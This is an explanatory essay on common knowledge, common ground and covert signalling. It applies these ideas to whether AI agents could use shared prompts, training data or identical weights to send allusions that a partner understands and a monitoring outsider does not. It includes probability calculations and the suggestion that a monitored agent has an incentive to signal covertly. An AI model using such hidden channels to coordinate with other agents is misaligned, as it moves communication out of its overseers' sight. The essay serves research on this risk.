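# Shared context as a channel for implicit communication between AI agents

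## Common knowledge, common ground and messages that depend on them

A speaker can rely on background that only one of two listeners has, so that both hear the same words but only that listener understands what the speaker meant. People do this with family jokes, quotations and references to films. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the conditions under which it succeeds since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI systems can do it.

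Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had language models play a picture game in which the player who gives a clue scores only if some, but not all, of the other players pick out its card. In one round, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose a card with a turkey on it and gave the clue "The family meeting was even more awkward than I remembered." The clue referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in a short story. One other player had the same story in its instructions, and only that player could recognize the reference.

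The sender is the player who gives the clue, and the partner is the listener meant to understand it. An outsider hears the whole message but lacks the background. The outsider may be a rival in a game, a stranger on a bus, or a person or program monitoring what AI systems write to one another. Ahuja and colleagues connect such messages with worries about deception by models and steganography, the hiding of one message inside another.

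The turkey clue is an allusion, a reference whose meaning depends on knowing a particular story, event or work. The partner had to use the story to get from "family meeting" to the dinner, and from the dinner to the turkey. Nobody had arranged for the phrase to stand for a turkey, whereas people who use a cipher agree on a key before they send anything. An enciphered message is also usually gibberish without the key, but the clue keeps an ordinary meaning. An outsider reads a complete remark about an uncomfortable gathering and might reasonably look for a card with people on it.

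Some private language falls between a code and an allusion. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) lists expressions that researchers collected from couples, including "Let's go for a bike ride" as an invitation to smoke marijuana. The sentence sounds innocent, as an allusion does, but repeated use has made it a code, and either partner could use it after forgetting how it began. A first-time allusion has no such precedent, so whether it is understood depends entirely on what the sender and the partner know, including what they know about each other.

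### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

Knowledge is shared when each member of a group has it, whether or not they know that the others have it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. (The vocabulary varies: some philosophers call the first "mutual knowledge", while Clark uses "mutual" for the second.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with two ways of sending the same news. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message in a separate email. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she instead addresses one email to both, each can also see that the other has received it.

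This difference can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells an old puzzle about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces. Two diners are enough to illustrate it. Cathy and Mark are both messy, and each sees the other's face but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is messy, which makes this shared knowledge. But Cathy does not know that Mark knows it, because her own face might be clean, and then he would not see anyone messy.

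Now the cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped it off. At the first ring neither moves. Cathy reasons that if she were clean, Mark would have realized at once that the cook meant him and reached for a napkin. He did not, so she must be messy. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces. Both diners already knew that at least one of them was messy. From the announcement, each also learned that the other knew this, and neither could have worked out the answer without it.

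The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). He began with a state of affairs, such as an announcement that everyone hears, and asked what it must be like for the endless list to follow from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's plain wording of his answer, a proposition *p* is common knowledge in a group if the group is in a situation *S* that meets three conditions:

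1. Everyone has reason to believe that they are in *S*.
2. *S* gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that they are in *S*.
3. *S* gives everyone reason to believe that *p*.

Lewis added the premise that the people involved have reason to think they share standards of reasoning and background information. He used this premise to derive each level of the chain from the one before. Cathy heard the cook's announcement, so she has reason to believe that someone is messy. She also has reason to believe that Mark heard it and that he draws the same conclusions she does. She therefore has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that someone is messy. Mark can reason the same way about her, and she has reason to believe that he can, which gives the next level. Lewis's informal proof had a gap, which later philosophers have closed in several ways.

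The links in this chain are reasons to believe, and a person can have a reason to believe something without believing it. The three conditions also do not guarantee that *p* is true. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge" for that reason.

### Common ground

Ordinary conversation relies on common ground, which is looser than common knowledge. It consists of the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a conversation take to be mutual. The expression goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from a simple version in which common ground is just common belief: everyone believes *p*, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. On this version, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. He then loosens the definition, because people also assume things for the sake of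 a conversation, or keep up a pretence that both of them recognise. Clark, a psychologist, defines the common ground of two people as the sum of their mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. Both definitions allow common ground to contain falsehoods.

People can also be wrong about what the common ground is. Clark imagines standing on a beach with his son, looking at a shell. He assumes they both take it for a snail shell, and his son assumes they both take it for a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until Clark later asks what his son thought of the snail shell, and his son replies, "What snail shell?" Each had acted on his own estimate of what they had in common, which is all anyone can do. The sender of an allusion has to make two such estimates, one about the partner and one about the outsider.

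The two estimates are of different things. To look for a story behind the words, the partner needs some reason to think that the sender had that story in mind and expected it to be recognized, while an outsider needs only to know the story. Clark describes a spy who learns as much about a woman as her friend knows. This knowledge is not common ground between the spy and the woman, but it could well be enough to decode a remark meant for the friend. An allusion is therefore private only to the extent that outsiders lack the knowledge behind it.

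### Why nobody computes the endless chain

Taken literally, the definition of common belief requires people to hold more propositions in mind than they can. In an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025), Clark counts the propositions in the first four levels of the chain. Two people would need 30, three would need 120, and a guide with nine tourists would need more than 11,000. Some theorists therefore stop the chain at about the third level. Others, notably Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, have argued that speakers could never tell mutual knowledge from knowledge they merely share, because they would have to make an infinite series of checks in the time it takes to understand a sentence.

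The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground finds this last argument seriously flawed because the argument assumes that people must verify the levels one by one, when a single short statement can represent all of them. The entry considers it a harder question whether anyone could have infinitely many beliefs about other people's beliefs, and that question remains open. Lewis's account does not depend on the answer, because people can have reasons for infinitely many levels of belief but form only the first few, as far as their ability to infer takes them. Lewis described the whole series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

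According to Clark, people look for a basis, which is a piece of evidence available to both of them that plays the part of Lewis's situation *S*. Even a plain reference needs one. *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) gives an example in which Ann reads in the morning paper that *Monkey Business* is playing that night, and later asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Ann's having read the paper is not enough for the question to work. She also has to be confident that, once she has asked it, she and Bob can establish which film she means.

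One basis for common ground is personal: something two people did or witnessed together. In Stalnaker's example, two people are sitting in a room in the evening, aware of each other, when a power cut puts out all the lights. They immediately share a common belief that the lights have gone out, and neither has to reason about the other's reasoning. If they already took it for granted that the clocks stop when the power fails, it is also common belief that the clocks have stopped. Past conversations can also be a basis for common ground, as long as both people remember them.

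A communal basis for common ground comes from membership of a group. Once two strangers discover that they are both classical music enthusiasts, they can assume that their common ground includes who Mozart was and what a minor key is. Clark distinguishes the inside information that members expect one another to have from the outside information that everyone else has about them. For example, people who aren't ophthalmologists can safely assume that an ophthalmologist knows the diseases of the eye, even if they can't name many of those diseases themselves. An allusion that relies on a communal basis has the advantage that partners the sender has never met can understand it, and the drawback that every other member of the group can too.

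Bases also differ in strength, and the same basis can be good evidence for one thing and poor evidence for another. A father and son looking at a shell together have excellent reason to treat its presence as common ground, but hardly any reason to treat its age that way.

### What language-model agents can share

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A language-model agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it a task and observations, carries out its actions or passes on its messages, and returns the results to it as further input. When a message alludes to a story, an agent counts as knowing the story if its text is in the agent's prompt, or if training has left enough of it in the weights for the agent to use.

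Two agents may have the same text in their prompts, as when Ahuja and colleagues put the same ten short stories in two players' instructions. They may also share a history of interaction, if the program records it and shows it to them. In the picture game, the models had no memory of earlier rounds by default, but in some runs they could see the last three. Agents may also share training data. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, so nearly all of them would recognize a reference to *Hamlet*. Finally, two agents may be instances of one model, with the same weights. Such agents tend to make similar associations even when their prompts differ.

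Clark's two kinds of basis only partly fit these cases. A recorded history of interaction is much like a personal basis, and training data is much like a communal one. Text in a prompt can be as private as a personal experience, even if the two agents have never met. Identical weights have no close human counterpart. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark argues that chatbots can establish only limited common ground with people, because they have no childhoods or home towns to remember and belong to no cultural community except that of English speakers. This argument does not easily extend to two agents talking to each other, because they may share much background that no person monitoring them has.

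Shared context of any of these kinds does not amount to common knowledge. Two agents that have the same ten stories but no information about each other's prompts are in the same position as Fred and Barney after the separate emails. Ahuja and colleagues partly closed this gap in the games with a declared partner. Each agent's prompt described the other as a fan of the same stories and suggested using them to interpret the other's clues. This gave each agent a reason to believe that its partner knew the stories, and some reason to believe that its partner also knew about the arrangement. Agents outside a designed experiment will often not be told any of this.

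This raises the question of whether an agent of this kind can use a shared background selectively, so that a partner understands a message and an outsider does not. It also raises the question of whether the agent can tell who shares that background without being told.

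## Theory of speaking to one listener and not another

Ahuja and colleagues define a general task of which their picture game is one instance. The sender has an intended audience, which includes at least one listener but not all of them. Every listener hears the message and interprets it. The sender succeeds only if every intended listener recovers the intended meaning and no other listener does.

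The picture game is more lenient because its rules don't specify an audience. A sender can score when an outsider guesses correctly and the partner does not.

### A calculation with one partner and two outsiders

Suppose that a sender wants to reach one partner while two outsiders listen, and that all three guess independently. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. The partner understands a literal clue with probability 0.95, and each outsider understands it with probability 0.9. The chance that only the partner understands is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0095. If the sender instead alludes to a story that the partner knows, the partner understands with probability 0.9 and each outsider with probability 0.25. The chance that only the partner understands rises to 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.506.

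The sender may not be sure that the partner knows the story. Let *s* be the probability the sender assigns to the partner knowing it, which later evidence may change. A partner who doesn't know the story is in the same position as an outsider, so the chance of success becomes (0.9*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*)) × 0.5625. The last column of the table applies the picture game's looser rule to the same clues.

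| Clue | Partner understands | Only the partner understands | Some but not all understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.950 | 0.0095 | 0.230 |
| Allusion, *s* = 1 | 0.900 | 0.506 | 0.888 |
| Allusion, *s* = 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.323 | 0.725 |
| Allusion, *s* = 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.177 | 0.595 |

Even at *s* = 0.1, the allusion is almost 19 times as likely as the literal clue to reach the partner alone. A sender who loses nothing by failing should therefore allude even with little confidence in the partner. Alluding is risky if the partner badly needs the message, because at *s* = 0.1 the partner misses it about two times in three. The last column also shows that a high score in the picture game is weak evidence of a private understanding. At *s* = 0.1 the sender would still score in about 60% of rounds, often because an outsider made a lucky guess.

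Doubt about whether the outsiders know the story lowers the chance of success more than doubt about whether the partner does. If the partner certainly knows it but each outsider has an even chance of knowing it, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.425² = 0.163, about half of what it is when only the partner's knowledge is in doubt. These figures assume that the outsiders guess independently. If neither outsider knows the story but the two always guess alike, as copies of one model might, they count as one outsider, and the allusion succeeds with probability 0.675.

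### How speakers and listeners reason about each other

The calculation takes each listener's chance of understanding as given. The rational speech act framework, a family of probabilistic models from cognitive science, tries to derive such chances from what speakers and listeners expect of each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The framework then has three layers:

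1. A literal listener considers only what the word means. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of one half each.
2. A speaker chooses a word by asking how well it would work on the literal listener. The utility of a word is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener picks the right object, minus any cost of saying the word. The speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp(*α* × utility), where *α* measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one. With *α* = 1 and no costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" equally often.
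3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the speaker. "Blue" is more likely to come from a speaker who means the square (one half) than from one who means the circle (one third). If all three objects were equally likely to begin with, this listener now gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

The pragmatic listener goes beyond a word's literal meaning by considering what else the speaker could have said. The literal listener is only a starting point that keeps the reasoning from going on forever. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) notes that researchers usually treat the literal listener as a "dummy" component and do not claim that such listeners exist. In richer versions of the model, the pragmatic listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and habits of speech. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank) says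 these versions can account for irony, hyperbole and metaphor.

The basic framework has one listener, whom the speaker wants to help. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, added an eavesdropper. In their word game, Alice gives hints about secret keywords that Bob can see, while Eve tries to work out the message without the keywords. The risk from Eve takes the place of the cost of speaking, so that the utility of a hint to Alice is

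*β* log *L* + *ε* log(1 − *E*).

Here *L* is the probability that the literal listener recovers the meaning, and *E* is the probability that Eve does. The weight *β* measures how much a misunderstanding would hurt at that point in the game, and *ε* measures how much an interception would. Both are between 0 and 1. On the last turn, if one interception can no longer lose the game, *ε* is 0 and Alice can speak plainly.

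Bob works backwards from the hint, as before. If all meanings were equally likely initially, he gives each one a weight proportional to *L*^(*αβ*) × (1 − *E*)^(*αε*). His interpretation therefore depends on Eve's chance of understanding, even though his only task is to understand Alice.

For example, suppose two of the keywords are "star" and "jazz", and Alice's hint is "fusion". The hint fits both equally well, since stars run on nuclear fusion and jazz fusion is a style of music, so *L* is one half for each. Suppose also that Alice's earlier hints for "jazz" were all musical. Eve has seen Alice's earlier hints, and would connect "fusion" with those for "jazz" with probability 0.8 and with those for "star" with probability 0.1. Let *α*, *β* and *ε* all be 1, and let Alice have equally good alternatives for either keyword. Then "star" gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "jazz" gets 0.5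 × 0.2 = 0.1. Bob should be about 82% confident that Alice means "star", because for "jazz" she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve could so easily connect with the earlier ones.

Bob does best by modelling what Alice believes about Eve, so he needs the *E* that Alice has in mind. Lupu and colleagues show that this holds whenever *ε* is above 0. If Alice hasn't noticed the musical pattern, and thinks Eve equally unlikely to guess either keyword, her choice of "fusion" gives Bob no reason to prefer the star. Bob would then be overconfident if he reasoned from what Eve can really do.

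Alice can also be wrong about Eve. Even if Bob is certain to understand her and she always picks the hint she thinks safest, she still runs that hint's actual risk of interception. When she chooses this way, she does best as long as she is right about which hint is safest, so Lupu and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that her model of Eve must be exactly right.

The derivation assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what a hint could mean, but they may not. Lupu and colleagues point out that a player who has never heard of nuclear fusion will not connect "fusion" with "star". An allusion such as the turkey clue exploits this kind of difference in knowledge. Lupu and colleagues suggest that a newer model could beat an older one in the same way, by alluding to news from after the older model's training data ends.

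The framework also takes the list of possible messages as given. As Degen puts it, it "simply is not a theory of alternatives". It can rank an allusion against a literal clue, but it doesn't explain how a sender thinks of the allusion, which may well be the hardest part.

### When a second audience makes talk more or less honest

Bob can take Alice's hints at face value because she wants him to get the right answer, but many listeners can't be sure that a speaker wants this. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Farrell and Gibbons asked when two listeners can believe the same sender, and how the answer depends on whether the sender speaks to them privately or publicly. "Cheap talk" means claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify.

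In their model, the sender knows which of two states the world is in. Each listener chooses one of two actions and does best by matching it to the state. The sender also has a stake in each choice, and gains or loses when a listener chooses correctly rather than wrongly. In private, honest talk is possible with a listener only if the sender gains in both states, because otherwise the sender would lie in one of them. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so the two stakes add up. Honest talk is then possible if neither total is negative. (There is always another equilibrium, in which the sender's words carry no information and the listeners ignore them.)

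So a sender who can be honest with each listener in private can also be honest in public, but the reverse is not always true. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, and the table restates payoffs from their test as the sender's gain from a correct choice in each of the two states.

| Case | First listener | Second listener | Total in public | Where honest talk is possible |
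|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 35, 35 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 10, 10 | In public, and in private with the first |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 10, 10 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | −5, −5 | Only in private with the first |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | −35, −35 | Nowhere |

A firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands may be a case of mutual discipline. It would always claim to be doing well if it spoke only to the rating agency, and badly if it spoke only to the union, so neither would have reason to believe it. When it speaks to both together, these incentives conflict and can cancel out. Letters of recommendation illustrate subversion, since the writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter.

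Battaglini and Makarov ran these games with 48 Princeton students. In the mutual-discipline game, senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, but only 43% and 63% of the time in the two private versions. In ten comparisons of a public game with one of its private versions, senders behaved as the theory predicts in all ten and listeners in eight. The largest failure was in the game of one-sided discipline, where senders told the truth 92% of the time but the second listener acted on what they said only 17% of the time. These listeners seem to have focused on their own conflict with the sender and partly ignored how the other listener restrained the sender. The experiment suggests that people do not find it easy to take another listener into account, much as Bob has to do with Eve, although the listeners improved with practice.

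In Farrell and Gibbons's model, everyone understands whatever the sender says in public. An allusion that only one listener understands would let the sender speak to that listener privately, even in public. Their conditions imply that this would help in a case of subversion, because the sender could again be honest with the friendly listener. In a case of mutual discipline, a listener should believe a plain public statement but distrust an allusion, because the other listener doesn't understand it and so can't keep the sender honest.

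### Signals that only similar people notice

So far the sender has known who the partner is, but a speaker often faces a mixed audience and wants to find the like-minded people in it without antagonizing the rest. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) defines a covert signal as one that its intended audience receives accurately and other people do not. For example, US president George W. Bush often said he opposed the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Most listeners would have found this unremarkable, but many evangelical conservatives took it as a commitment to overturning the right to abortion.

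In the model of Smaldino and colleagues, any two members of a population have a fixed chance of being similar enough to work well together. Each member sends either an open signal or a covert one. Open signals reach more people and show all of them whether the sender is similar. Covert signals reach fewer people, and only similar ones notice them. Receivers then like the sender, dislike them or stay neutral. "Generous" receivers stay neutral toward someone whose signal they have not noticed, while "churlish" receivers dislike anyone they do not know to be similar.

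The members then meet in one of two ways. If they can choose their partners, people who like each other are more likely to pair up, and only similar pairs gain anything. Open signals always do better here because they sort people more accurately. If members have to work with whoever is at hand, every pair gains, but a person whose partner dislikes them takes a penalty, and mutual dislike can increase the penalty for both. Covert signals do better here if enough receivers are generous, which means the proportion of churlish receivers has to stay below (1 − *k*)/(1 − *kq*), where *k* is the chance that two people are similar and *q* is the reach of covert signals relative to open ones. With *k* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.25, covert signals do better until about 92% of receivers are churlish.

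When both kinds of meeting occur, covert signals do better than open ones if people often have to work with whoever is at hand, similar people are rare, dislike does a lot of harm and people are not too good at choosing partners. Covert signals also have to be fairly hard to notice, even for similar people. If every similar person noticed them, anyone who noticed nothing could conclude that the sender was different from them, and staying neutral toward the sender would make less sense. When similar people are common, open signals do better however much harm dislike does.

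Smaldino and colleagues assume that dissimilar people never notice a covert signal. A simpler model by van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, drops this assumption. A sender earns *b* for each like and loses *c* for each dislike, in an audience of *n* people of whom a fraction *d* are outsiders. The expected payoffs are:

- open signal: *R*[(1 − *d*)*nb* − *dnc*]
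- covert signal: *r*(1 − *d*)*nb* − *r*′*dnc*

*R* is the chance that anyone picks up an open signal, and *r* and *r*′ are the chances that insiders and outsiders pick up a covert one. From Americans' reactions to political tweets, van der Does and colleagues estimated these at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Covert tweets were only slightly harder for opponents to recognize than for allies. Even so, if a dislike hurts the sender as much as a like helps, covert signals do better once outsiders make up more than 40% of the audience. If a dislike hurts half as much as a like helps, the threshold is 57%.

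The comparison leaves out the option of saying nothing. With equal costs and benefits, a covert signal loses more than it earns once outsiders exceed about 55% of the audience, so the sender would do better to stay silent. Van der Does and colleagues ran an experiment with 481 people, who shared about five fewer tweets as the number of political opponents in an audience of ten rose from one to nine. A larger proportion of the tweets they did share were covert. Raising the cost of a dislike had no clear effect, but the most anyone stood to lose by it was 20 cents.

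If an AI agent could not choose its co-workers, and a monitor would penalize it for openly coordinating with some of them, its position would be much like that of people who have to work with whoever is available. It would have an incentive to signal covertly, if it could.

### Whether language models reason this way

These models describe senders and listeners who act as though they had made certain calculations, but they can't show that anyone actually makes those calculations. In the covert-signalling model, the strategy could spread because people copy those who do well, without anyone thinking about an audience. Van der Does and colleagues could not tell whether their participants meant to signal an identity or were just trying to earn more. Similarly, a language model might learn to speak selectively in training without representing what any listener knows.

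One testable prediction of the rational speech act framework is that an agent that interprets messages by reasoning about a speaker should interpret them in line with what it would say itself. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on 12 language models with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but sound absurd as assertions. They asked each model how likely a person in each of 12 situations would be to say such a sentence and, separately, how likely a person who had said it was to be in each situation.

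Every model ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the two sets of answers picked out the same situations in only four of the 24 cases. Most often, a model accepted that the speaker was in a situation where, by the model's own account, nobody would say the sentence. Step-by-step reasoning made this more common. The sentence is a well-known puzzle in philosophy, and the written reasoning suggested that models were recalling a rule about it.

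This is evidence against the idea that these models generally interpret speech by simulating a speaker, but it does not settle how they interpret allusions. No model could have memorized a rule about a new clue for a turkey, so it might have to reason about the speaker. The evidence also comes from 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, which is not one of Anthropic's strongest.

A model that is good at solving other players' allusions may still be poor at composing one that only its partner will understand. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models, especially open-weight ones, are better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does, although larger and proprietary models showed a different pattern. When Lupu and colleagues had language models choose hints in their word game, the models often ignored the risk of interception.

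## Theory of inferring that a listener shares a reference

A sender who has no direct information about what a listener knows must estimate it from what the listener says and does. Suppose the sender wants to allude to a niche story and initially puts the probability that the listener knows it at 0.1. As before, listeners who know the story solve an allusion to it with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.25.

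Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Each observation multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the listener knows the story than if the listener doesn't. For a solved clue, the ratio is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6.

| Clues solved in a row | Odds | Probability that the listener knows the story |
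|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5.18 | 0.84 |

A missed clue changes the odds that a listener knows the story more than a solved one does. Listeners who know the story miss a clue with probability 0.1 and others with probability 0.75, so a miss divides the odds by 7.5, while a solved clue multiplies them by 3.6. After three solved clues, one miss lowers the probability that the listener knows the story from 0.84 to 0.41.

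The strength of the evidence also depends on the clue. If insiders solve a literal clue with probability 0.95 and outsiders with probability 0.9, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the listener is an insider by only 1.06. A clue whose ordinary meaning points to the wrong card is a much better test. If the remark about an awkward family meeting led most outsiders to choose a card with people on it, and only one in 20 chose the turkey, one correct answer would multiply the odds by 18, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.67.

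A third kind of listener may never have read the story but happen to think like the sender, as a copy of the same model might, and solve each clue with probability 0.8. Suppose the sender initially gives a probability of 0.2 to the listener being of this kind. After three solved clues, the probability that the listener knows the story is only 0.39, and it is more likely that the two think alike. This hardly changes the prediction for the next clue, which the listener has a 0.81 chance of solving, compared with 0.79 if the sender had ignored the third kind of listener. The sender can therefore predict correctly that a listener will understand, even when it is wrong about why.

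A player in the picture game who remembered earlier votes could reason this way, but Ahuja and colleagues saw little sign that the models did.

### Evidence from what a listener says

Suppose the listener, unprompted, mentions a detail that appears in the story and hardly anywhere else, such as a peculiar name for a dog. Someone who knows the story might do this in one conversation out of 20, and someone who doesn't might come up with the same name by chance in one out of 10,000. Someone who knows the story is therefore 500 times likelier to make the remark. Hearing it raises the probability that the listener knows the story from 0.1 to 0.98, which would otherwise take five solved clues in a row.

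Producing the detail is stronger evidence than guessing correctly because it is harder to do by luck. A listener who picks blindly from four cards is right a quarter of the time, so a correct choice can multiply the odds that the listener shares the reference by at most four, unless the clue misleads outsiders. Someone making conversation could say almost anything, and so is very unlikely to match the detail by accident.

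But such remarks are rare, and their absence is weak evidence. If the listener doesn't mention the story in a conversation, the probability that they know it falls from 0.1 to about 0.095, while a missed clue lowers it to 0.015. A sender who wants to find out quickly may do better to try an allusion than to wait for a remark.

Clark describes an experiment in which he and Ellen Isaacs asked one person to tell another how to arrange postcards of New York landmarks. Neither knew beforehand whether the other was a New Yorker. One speaker called a building "Citicorp Center", which suggested that she knew the city, and her listener asked about the angle of the photograph, which suggested that he did not. From such clues, participants could tell New Yorkers from other people 85% of the time after two postcards. Jokes may work similarly. *Signals of humor* (Bryant and Flamson, 2013) discusses a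 theory that a deliberate joke is an honest signal that speaker and audience share information, and so helps people judge how similar they are.

People can also fake such evidence. In another of Clark's examples, a man in a casino uses gambling jargon to make a woman think he is an expert. If outsiders had learned the dog's name from an earlier message and repeated it in one conversation out of 100, the likelihood ratio would fall from 500 to 5. The remark would then raise the probability from 0.1 to only 0.36.

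A partner who recognizes an unusual detail in an allusion can be fairly sure that the sender knows the story. The sender's only evidence that the partner knows it too is the partner's correct guess. The partner's evidence is weaker when the allusion could easily pass for an ordinary remark, since many people who have never read the story might mention an awkward family meeting.

### Why one-sided inference is not common knowledge

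Suppose the sender overhears the listener mention the dog's name to somebody else and is now 98% sure that the listener knows the story. The listener doesn't know that the sender knows it too, and so has no reason to look for references to it in the sender's remarks. Clark makes the same point with Sherlock Holmes, who can identify a shoemaker by the calluses on his thumb. Unless the shoemaker realizes this, his occupation is not common ground between them.

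Adding another level of knowledge may not be enough. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) describes a game in which students each write down the name of a US state without conferring. Everyone wins $10 if they all choose the same state, as long as it isn't the one they are in. If their professor has just told the class that she grew up in Maine, Maine is the obvious choice. If she whispers it to each student as a secret, they all know it, but none of them has reason to expect the others to write it down. If she also whispers to each student that she is telling everyone, but that all the others think they are the only one who knows, then every student knows that every student knows, and Maine is still not the obvious choice.

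Many philosophers think that longer versions of this story rule out any finite number of levels. Lederman points out that the whispers may fail simply because they are complicated and strange, so a student can't be confident that the others have followed them.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players can confirm the same news to each other many times and still be unable to act on it. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) tells the story with two generals, here called Nora and Sam. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each earns 1. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a prepared enemy, loses *M*, which is set to 4 here. A general who stays in camp earns 0.

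There is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, and only Nora learns whether it is. If the enemy is unprepared, her computer sends a message to Sam's. Sam's computer automatically confirms receipt, Nora's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, an average of 99 get through. Nora and Sam each see how many messages their own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

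The argument that neither will attack goes step by step:

1. Suppose Sam has received nothing. Either the enemy is prepared (10%) or it is unprepared and Nora's message got lost (0.9%). The enemy is therefore prepared with a probability of about 92%, and Sam stays in camp.
2. Suppose Nora knows that the enemy is unprepared but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost or Sam's confirmation did. The loss of her message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because Sam's confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. If her message got lost, Sam will stay in camp. Nora would need to be at least 80% sure of him to risk losing 4 for the sake of gaining 1, so she stays in camp too.
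3. Suppose Sam has received Nora's first message but nothing after it. It is again slightly more likely than not that his own confirmation got lost, in which case Nora will stay in camp. So he does the same.
4. The same reasoning applies after two messages, three messages or any other number.

The generals therefore never attack in the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that neither could improve on alone. They don't attack even after 99 messages have arrived, and a more reliable connection doesn't help. Most people would probably attack long before then. The argument depends on each general following the reasoning all the way and expecting the other to do so.

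The generals would do better without the confirmations. If Nora sends a single message and expects no reply, she can be 99% sure that it will arrive, and Sam can attack when he gets it. When the computers send confirmations, a missing one is bad news, and that possibility undermines the plan. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* makes a related point about a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. If a mediator sent Nora and Sam one message each, with the same 1% risk of loss, each could attack on receiving it and they would succeed, even though neither knew for certain that the other had been listening.

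### Common *p*-belief

The number of messages is thus a poor measure of how close two players are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) uses a better measure, common *p*-belief. A fact has this status in a group when each member considers it at least *p* likely, each also considers it at least *p* likely that all of them do so, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this amounts to common knowledge in most standard models.

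As with Lewis's definition, nobody has to work through the endless list. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proves that it is enough to find a situation in which everyone gives a probability of at least *p* both to the situation itself and to the fact in question. In the version with one unconfirmed message, that situation is the arrival of Nora's message. Whenever it arrives, Sam is certain that it has and Nora is 99% sure, so it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared. In the version with confirmations, both generals always think that their last message probably got lost. Morris and Shin show that it is then never common *p*-belief that the enemy is unprepared, for any *p* of one half or more.

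The payoffs determine how high *p* has to be. If Nora knows that the enemy is unprepared and gives Sam a probability *q* of attacking, she can expect to earn *q* − *M*(1 − *q*) by attacking. This is at least zero when

*q* ≥ *M*/(*M* + 1).

If it is common *p*-belief that the enemy is unprepared, and *p* is at least this high, there is an equilibrium in which both generals attack. With *M* = 4 the threshold is 0.8. (Staying in camp remains an equilibrium too, so each general still needs some reason to expect the other to attack.)

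The threshold falls to *M*/(2*M* + 1) if both generals lose *M* when only one attacks, because staying in camp is then also risky.

| Loss *M*, for a gain of 1 | Threshold if each bears their own loss | Threshold if they share losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.497 |

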